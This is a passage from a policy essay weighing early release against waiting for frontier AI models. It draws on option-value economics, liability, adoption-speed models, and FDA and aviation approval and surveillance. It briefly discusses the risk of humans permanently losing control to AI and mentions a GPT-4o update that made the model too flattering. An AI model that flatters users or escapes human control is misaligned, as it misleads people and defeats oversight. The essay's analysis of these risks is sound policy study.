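If the only options are releasing now, worth 5, and never releasing, worth 0, the developer will release. But waiting is worth 9 if the developer learns the truth in the meantime. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, that advantage disappears and releasing now is best again. Releasing now is also better than waiting if the developer can withdraw a dangerous model before it does its full damage, because releasing is then worth 13. Waiting is therefore better only when the harm is hard to undo and people learn something during the delay.

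The simple comparison leaves out what economists call quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax on development that would lead someone who ignores future learning to the right decision. Here the tax is 9, because holding back is worth 9 but appears to be worth 0. With the tax, releasing now appears to be worth −4, so the developer waits. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the option always strengthens the case for delay but does not always justify it. If the chance of danger were 5%, releasing now would be worth 12.5 and waiting 9.5, so releasing now would be better even though the harm would be just as permanent.

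### How good the forecast has to be

The example also shows that a poor forecast can be enough for a decision when harm is irreversible. If the regulator would learn nothing by waiting, release is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below 13.3%, but if the regulator could learn by waiting, then waiting is better whenever that chance is above 7.1%. A regulator who can learn by waiting therefore needs to be confident only that the chance is above 7.1%, and can decide to wait without knowing whether it is 8%, 12% or 30%.

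That requirement becomes weaker as the possible loss grows. If a dangerous model caused a loss of 1,500 instead of 150, waiting would be better at any chance above about 0.7%. This appeals to people who worry about catastrophe, but others distrust the argument because a large enough loss makes almost any imagined danger justify delay. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities are personal judgments. A forecast can be less accurate when the harm is irreversible, but somebody still has to defend a lower limit on the probability.

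Ordinary estimates of benefit and harm can also matter more than the value of waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reviews a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. In that study, uncertainty about the forests' value justified protecting more of them, but this mattered much less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world.

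The theory's original result covers all-or-nothing decisions and benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of development. Later economists found cases with more complicated benefits in which the prospect of learning seemed to justify less caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that most of these exceptions disappear on closer inspection and that the other two probably matter little in practice. Two of these researchers had defended the effect before, but their argument is mathematical, so readers can check it.

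A more practical problem is that the value of waiting depends on how well the developer can test the model in the meantime. Suppose the test catches a dangerous model only some of the time. Waiting is then worth more than releasing now only if the test catches at least 71% of dangerous models. With a weaker test, the developer gives up a period of benefits and still releases too many dangerous models.

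### Paying for harm afterwards

A government could also leave the decision to the developer and make it pay for any damage. If the developer in the example receives all the benefits and would have to pay the full 150, it faces the same choice as society and will choose to wait, without the government having to forecast anything.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety rules: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability suits cases in which the company knows more about the risk, can pay for the harm and is likely to be sued. It also costs less to administer when harm is rare, because courts act only after someone has been hurt.

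AI developers clearly meet the condition about knowledge, because they understand their models better than any regulator does, but they can fail the conditions about money and lawsuits. If the developer in the example has assets of less than 110, it will release at once, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. It will also release at once if it expects to pay in fewer than 73% of the cases where the model does harm. That could easily happen with an open-weight model, because victims may not know which model harmed them.

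Liability is also weaker when developers are too optimistic. A developer that wrongly puts the chance of danger at 5% will release now even if it has unlimited assets and is certain to be sued. Guerreiro and colleagues preferred a cap on the number of testers to a tax on damage for the same reason.

Large irreversible harms tend to fail Shavell's test, since a company can compensate customers for leaked data but not for a pandemic. For smaller harms, liability may suffice, and a government that adds rules could be spending money on protection it already has. Rules and liability also work together, since a rule can set a minimum standard for dangers that would bankrupt a company, while liability gives companies a reason to deal with hazards the regulator hasn't thought of.

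### Learning by waiting or by use

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not development goes ahead from information that only development can produce. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, which strengthens the case for some development now. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think people can usually learn about environmental costs without development, as in the forest case. Recent economic models of AI reach different conclusions about how fast to proceed, largely because they make different assumptions about whether learning requires development.

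In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. The paper assumes that people learn about this risk as time passes, however little they use the technology. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology first where it would do the least damage and wait longer elsewhere.

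The recommended pace of adoption can be very slow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors would be stuck with the technology. After 20 years without trouble, the chance of a future disaster is still about 8%, and by their formula only about 3% of sectors should be using the technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies would adopt the technology too quickly, since companies bear only part of the damage. One remedy the two suggest is keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

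Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up through use, and is more likely to show up with wider use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if harmful, causes damage of 100 per period. There are two periods, and the second counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If use reveals the truth and people can then stop using AI, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 17%. Between those two figures, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it can enjoy the benefits in the second.

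In Gans's analysis, when AI adoption can't be reversed, expecting to learn about its harms can slow or speed early adoption, depending on how likely harm seems at the start. With an 8% chance of harm, a planner who expects to learn nothing would adopt AI fully at once, while one who expects to learn should start at about 65% of full scale, so that less of the economy is stuck if AI proves harmful. With an 11% chance, a planner who expects to learn nothing would not adopt AI at all, but one who expects to learn should start at about 44%.

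| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| From using it | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| From research or the passage of time | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table, and Gans's case for speed is strongest in the top left, so the two papers are compatible. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and Gans acknowledges that irreversibility is a reason for caution.

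Whether waiting allows useful learning depends on the danger and on whether release or training is delayed. Gans thinks laboratory study works well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials largely do, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Testers can find out whether a model helps with biological weapons before the company releases it, but no test can show how a generation of students will change once AI does their homework. Delaying release gives testers time to study dangers that can be tested in advance. Delaying training is harder to defend on these grounds because testers need the trained model, though researchers can still learn from smaller models in the meantime.

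When a developer can learn whether a model is harmful only by releasing it, a small trial offers a compromise. Suppose the developer in the first example gives the model to a tenth of its users for one period, and the trial reveals whether it is harmful. If benefits and harm both shrink to a tenth, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 1.5, or 8.5. That is nearly as good as waiting and learning the same thing without a trial, and better than an irreversible release to everyone at once. But if a single user could cause the whole loss of 150, the trial is worth −5, and the beta tests that Guerreiro and colleagues modelled fail under the same condition.

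### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and some side effects may become visible only after the technology has been in use long enough. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

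Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information. The company may use its private knowledge to go more slowly, but not to exceed the cap. Since the company likes risk more than society does, it will hold back only when it has learned something that should make society hold back too. They prove that no other rule in their model gives a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

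The guarantee doesn't protect against the regulator's own mistakes. The cap depends on the regulator's estimates of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be, so a speed limit still depends on a forecast, though one the regulator can revise at every step. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Training compute, pretraining loss and tested ability could each be used to measure scale, but each is a poor guide to danger.

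They also call the 2023 open letter premature in hindsight. The letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face hack became public. Hindsight is also a poor test of such a decision. In the worked example, releasing at once turns out well nine times out of ten, yet waiting is still the better choice when it reveals the truth. The letter should be judged by whether six months would have taught people enough to be worth the delay.

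### Using the time to build protection

A delay can also be useful if people use it to make the technology safer, even if they learn nothing new about whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when harm becomes easier to prevent over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a delay can improve safety.

Gan considers a regulator that wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying AI by no more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. The example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By those judgments, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task takes 18 months at full speed, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. To meet the limit, safety research has to reduce the danger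 from the final model about 57-fold, or halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the laboratory's computing power, so the work takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay.

If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to 34 months and no policy would let the regulator keep both promises, so it would have to accept more danger or a longer delay. Someone therefore has to forecast the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

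Gan proposes that the laboratory spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory can do the originally planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

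Those results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of such a catastrophe, and the model assumes that safety knowledge gained on early systems protects later ones. The timing of the danger is more useful for deciding when to act. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capabilities grow fastest, so a regulator who waits for signs of trouble could have almost no time left to respond. A pause at the start adds little risk because the early models are much less dangerous.

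### What people cannot undo

The argument for waiting is only as strong as the claim that the harm is irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It suggests asking how much an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and how much of it they could reverse if they tried.

Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies and a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't lose that ability. Deaths are completely irreversible. A developer can usually stop harm from a chatbot's bad behaviour by changing or withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but it can't undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

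Dependence on AI lies between reversible and irreversible harm. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes how a polluted lake may not recover when the pollution stops. Algae can persist because the nutrients now circulate within the lake, and the trout may never return if another fish has taken their place. Similarly, if a company has let go of the people who used to do a job, switching off the AI doesn't bring back their skills. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they turned out to harm learning.

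Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to change only while its harms are still unknown. By the time people discover the harms, they depend on the technology. In the worked example, releasing now is better than waiting as long as a dangerous model would do less than 100 units of harm before someone withdraws it. If dependence raises that harm from 60 to 120 units, waiting is better again. The developer therefore has to predict how quickly people will come to depend on the model, which may be easier than predicting every harm it could do.

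Both sides of the dilemma can be weakened. Laboratory tests reveal some harms while a technology is still easy to change. Keeping alternatives available makes later change easier, and Gans recommends publicly funding designs that companies have neglected so that regulators have something to switch to. Choices made for military reasons led civilian nuclear power to adopt designs that were hard to abandon, although others might have been safer or more efficient.

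Delay also causes permanent harm. A patient who dies before a helpful model is approved can't benefit from it. In the worked example, raising the benefits from 10 to 14 per period would change the better choice from waiting to releasing now, which would be worth 13 compared with 12.6 for waiting. But a year's delay forfeits only a year of benefits, while a catastrophe that ends human control could forfeit the benefits of all later years as well.

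### Waiting to legislate

Opponents of new rules use the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a regulator that waits keeps an option, as a company does when it postpones an investment. Passing a law gives up that option, and a law written before the problems are known may be a bad one. Rinehart adds that governments can already act in the meantime, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers.

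The argument is sound where rules are harder to undo than the harm they prevent. Suppose a government holds back the model in the first example for one period, but the hold might become permanent because Congress can't agree to lift it. A permanent hold is worth nothing, so the expected value of waiting falls from 9 as the chance of a permanent hold rises. If that chance exceeds 44%, releasing now is better, even though the model's harm would be irreversible.

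But inaction can also be irreversible. In Fisher and Hanemann's study of lakes, a government that controls pollution and later learns that the lake was never in danger can allow the pollution again. If it waits and the damage becomes irreversible, controls come too late. The OECD chapter describes both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, where governments can't recover the money they spend on preventing warming and can't reverse the warming either. Rinehart's real option and the environmentalists' option are the same idea, and it adds value to whichever choice is easier to undo.

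For AI, the case for waiting differs from rule to rule. Developers can't recover the money they spend to meet a requirement to secure model weights, but a legislature can repeal the requirement, while nobody can recover stolen weights. A detailed statute on how chatbots should behave is harder to defend early, because companies can fix most such faults after they appear and the statute may soon be out of date. For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention. That works for a danger that gives some warning and grows slowly enough for the government to respond, but Anthropic's January break-in, which went unnoticed for a long time, shows that it isn't safe to assume early warning.

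The preparations that Winter and Bullock recommend would make waiting to legislate more useful. Lawmakers who want to restrict a model now can write an expiry date into the rule, which makes the restriction less likely to become permanent. But the rule lapses if they can't agree to renew it, even when evidence collected in the meantime shows that the danger is real.

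## Approval and surveillance in drugs, medical devices and aviation

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and aircraft have long had to weigh acting early against waiting for evidence, and they do some of both. They check a product before people use it, monitor it afterwards, and restrict or withdraw it if the first check missed a problem.

### What drug trials can find

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases before the FDA decides whether they may sell it, and often in a fourth phase afterwards. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

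| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find less common side effects | 25% to 30% |
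| 4, after approval | Several thousand | Varies | Continue to check safety | – |

Each phase of a drug trial usually exposes more people than the last, as each step of a staged release does. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, six or seven get through phase 3.

A trial's size limits which side effects it can detect. The 3/n limit for users of a staged release also applies to patients, and statisticians call it the "rule of three". It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that a side effect striking a share p of patients affects none of n people, equal to 5%. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, that side effect could still harm about 1,000 of them.

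Harms that develop slowly are harder to find because few patients take a drug for long before approval. For long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, such a programme could miss an immediate side effect that affects 1 person in 500 and one that affects 3 in 100 after a year of use. It could not detect a side effect that starts in the second year. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

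The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise the harm as a side effect. According to the FDA's guidance, severe liver injury stands out because it almost never happens spontaneously, whereas sudden death among heart patients does not. To detect an increase in a common event, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't take the drug. In a hypothetical example, 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year without the drug and 1.5% would with it. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

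A 2017 study by Downing, Shah and colleagues, summarized by katheride on the medical library blog *Hot Topics*, measured how often problems emerge after approval. It covered all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The FDA or the manufacturer took 123 safety actions on 71 of these drugs, or 32%. Three were withdrawals, 61 were new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 were safety announcements. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

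The study counts official actions, not injured patients, so a high number could partly reflect careful surveillance. It also shows that approved drugs rarely had to be withdrawn. Safety actions were about twice as common for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, which suggests that haste matters. They were less than half as common for drugs reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because the easiest cases were reviewed fastest.

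The FDA approves some drugs sooner through "accelerated approval", which relies on an early stand-in for the benefit patients want, such as a shrinking tumour instead of a longer life. These drugs had 2.2 times the rate of later safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found such actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, after a median of 2.2 years. Early approval makes later study more important, but companies don't always carry it out. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

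### Vioxx

Heart attacks are common enough that a drug can cause many more without any doctor noticing. In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that seemed less likely than older drugs to cause stomach ulcers. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the US Senate that about 5,000 patients had taken it before approval, with no increase in heart attacks or strokes (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004).

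In November 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found five times as many heart attacks among those taking high-dose Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, since patients without pain relief would have suffered and dropped out. Merck could therefore argue that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx was safe. The FDA changed the label in April 2002. In September 2004 a comparison with a placebo showed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but only after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in a medical journal.

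David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the same Senate hearing that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*). He based his estimate of cases on the risks in two Merck trials. His own study of patient records gave nearly 28,000 cases, which he considered extremely conservative.

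Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA, which had insisted that Merck's long-term trials track heart problems. Graham blamed the FDA for the delay, arguing that the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether it was still safe, so it had to admit a mistake to admit a danger. He also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. That standard protects patients when the question is whether a drug works, but it keeps a drug on sale when the evidence shows only that it is probably dangerous. Both witnesses were defending their own conduct, but their accounts are compatible. The required trials found the harm, and the FDA did little with the earlier warning.

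Frontier AI companies have the conflict of interest that Graham described, since they release their models and then judge whether to keep them in use. They also have an advantage over Merck, because they can easily give a new version to a random group of users and compare the results. But they have to measure the right outcome, and OpenAI did not do so when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update.

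### The cost of slower approval

Approval delays also harm patients who would have benefited from the drug. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees in return for review deadlines, which made the FDA faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also calculated an extreme upper limit on the harm, about 56,000 lost years, by assuming that faster review caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

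The upper limit is less extreme than it looks, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. It is also hard to reconcile with Graham's figures. His lowest estimate is that Vioxx killed about 26,000 people. If each lost a little over two years of life, the total would be more than 56,000 years. If each lost more than about five, the total would exceed the lower estimate of the benefits. But a slower review would not necessarily have stopped Vioxx, because a few more months of reading the same trials would not have revealed a risk that appeared after 18 months of use. The study therefore supports faster review better than it supports shorter trials.

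The right amount of caution depends on the disease. Regulators conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, calculates the error rate that would minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, it was 27.9%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, even 2.5% was too lenient. The FDA can vary its strictness by disease because companies apply for approval to treat a particular illness. A regulator approving a general-purpose model would have to make one decision covering medical research, homework and hacking, unless the developer could reliably separate those uses.

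### Devices that resemble older devices

The FDA checks medical devices in two ways. Premarket approval, the full review, is meant for the riskiest devices and requires scientific evidence that a device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, generally without clinical trials, as *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains.

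Medical device clearance relies on a prediction that small differences in design will have small effects on safety. Regulators can clear a long chain of small changes whose total effect nobody has tested. OpenAI's comparison of neighbouring versions of GPT-2 has the same weakness. In AI, a similar rule would let a developer release a model because it resembled one that testers had found harmless.

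Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Fully approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of recall of cleared devices, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind of recall. Cleared devices still made up 97% of those recalled because most devices go through clearance, so a simple count of recalls seems to favour full approval.

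The FDA reserves full approval for devices that can kill people when they fail, so these figures don't show that approval makes devices more dangerous. Nobody has run a fair test, which would send similar devices through both procedures. The study does show that devices still need surveillance after clinical trials. Other evidence suggests that the FDA has sent some devices through the wrong procedure. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. The FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices, and 13 of those were in the high-risk class that should normally have full approval. Trials might have revealed some of their faults sooner, though small trials could also have missed them.

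The National Academies' review of the clearance system, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the FDA's tools for devices already on sale could not replace a good review beforehand. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, gives this some support. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation, and that the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. The study found that recalls were uncommon overall but mostly involved products that had not been validated on patients. An early recall can mean that surveillance is working, but many of these faults were the kind that a trial on patients can reveal.

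### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's rules were also not designed for AI devices that change often. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI two years later.

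In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan need the usual review, and the device must keep its intended use.

Suppose a program finds signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided that it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The manufacturer couldn't release a retrained version that detects only 87%. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours too, it would have to go back to the FDA.

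The manufacturer has to predict what it will want to change, but not how well each change will work, because testing will show that. The plan therefore tolerates surprises fairly well, as long as the program keeps doing the same job and the tests cover what could go wrong. A frontier AI developer could use such a plan for routine updates, such as adjusting a model's safeguards or tone, if its tests covered the right faults. It couldn't use one for a new generation of models, because it can't list the abilities the next model will have. A regulator could write that limit into the plan by requiring a new review whenever an update raises scores on dangerous tasks by more than a set amount.

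### How aviation divides the work

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate for each design before airlines can fly it. To get one in the United States, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

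A catastrophic system failure on a large aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this, because by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of individual parts, and they design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. The calculation's accuracy depends on how completely they list the ways the system can fail, including the ways pilots might respond.

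Surveillance covers what that list leaves out. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge for the same reason. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others could report near misses. NASA runs it because NASA can't punish anyone. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

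When the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive. This is a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or operate it differently, and owners who ignore it must not fly the aircraft. The most drastic directives ground every aircraft of the type.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design it had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct any malfunction.

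Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but did not give the FAA an updated analysis. FAA engineers responsible for the certification later told investigators that they had not known about the change. The FAA therefore approved a weaker system than the one airlines received. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

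Surveillance then failed to catch the problem before the first crash. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the automatic control of the tail and landed safely, but their written report omitted some of the most important symptoms, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. It crashed the next day with a different crew, killing 189 people.

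The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a malfunction, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix. In December the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or one every two or three years. The second crash came in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first, and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other major regulators.

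Grounding worked because regulators knew where every 737 MAX was and could keep all of them on the ground. The aircraft returned to service in the United States after 20 months, with software that compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. But before that, the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying based on a forecast of how often pilots would cope, and the next crash came much sooner than the forecast implied. The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. The first ones returned to service about three weeks later, after inspections.

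### What carries over to frontier AI

Approval and surveillance both depend on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. Some of those conditions would be easier to meet if capabilities grew predictably.

| Condition | Drugs, devices and aircraft | Frontier AI | Depends on predictable capability growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The regulator approves a product for a stated purpose | Users find purposes after release | Yes for general-purpose models, because new abilities create new uses; much less for a product limited to one task |
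| Stable product | Significant changes need approval | Developers update models, and outsiders add tools and computation | Yes, because approval stays valid only while later gains remain within the range that testers allowed for |
| Known failure types | Decades of experience with liver damage, metal fatigue and similar faults | Some known types; new abilities may bring others | Yes, more than any other condition |
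| Ability to recall | Regulators can order recalls or ground a fleet | Only for models whose weights the developer still controls | No; it depends on control of the weights and on whether users have an alternative |

Developers can create the first condition themselves. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service can't give Mythos 5 their own instructions, so the service is closer to a device with an intended use. A regulator could approve it without predicting everything the underlying model might do, as long as users couldn't get around the restriction.

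A list of failure types would be harder to produce. Aviation built its list largely from accidents, which is too dangerous a method if the first AI accident could be a catastrophe. Near misses are a safer source, and reporting them requires no forecast of capability, since people describe what has already gone wrong. The American state laws on AI mostly require reports of actual harm, a standard that would have left out the narrow escape in Virginia. A confidential reporting system run by a body without power to punish would fill part of that gap. Its reports couldn't show how common a fault is, because reporting would be voluntary, but they could show that the fault exists.

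A closed AI model is easier to recall than an aircraft because its developer can change every copy at once. Airlines could fly other aircraft during the grounding, and patients could take other painkillers. Similarly, an older, safer model can replace a recalled AI model.

Surveillance also has less time to be useful in AI. The drugs in Downing's study had a median of 4.2 years between approval and the first safety action, and doctors were still prescribing most of them, so the warnings helped later patients. A company that releases a model every six months would have released eight more by then. Lessons from the old model would help with the newest one only if the two failed in similar ways, and a developer can count on that less when capabilities grow faster and less predictably.
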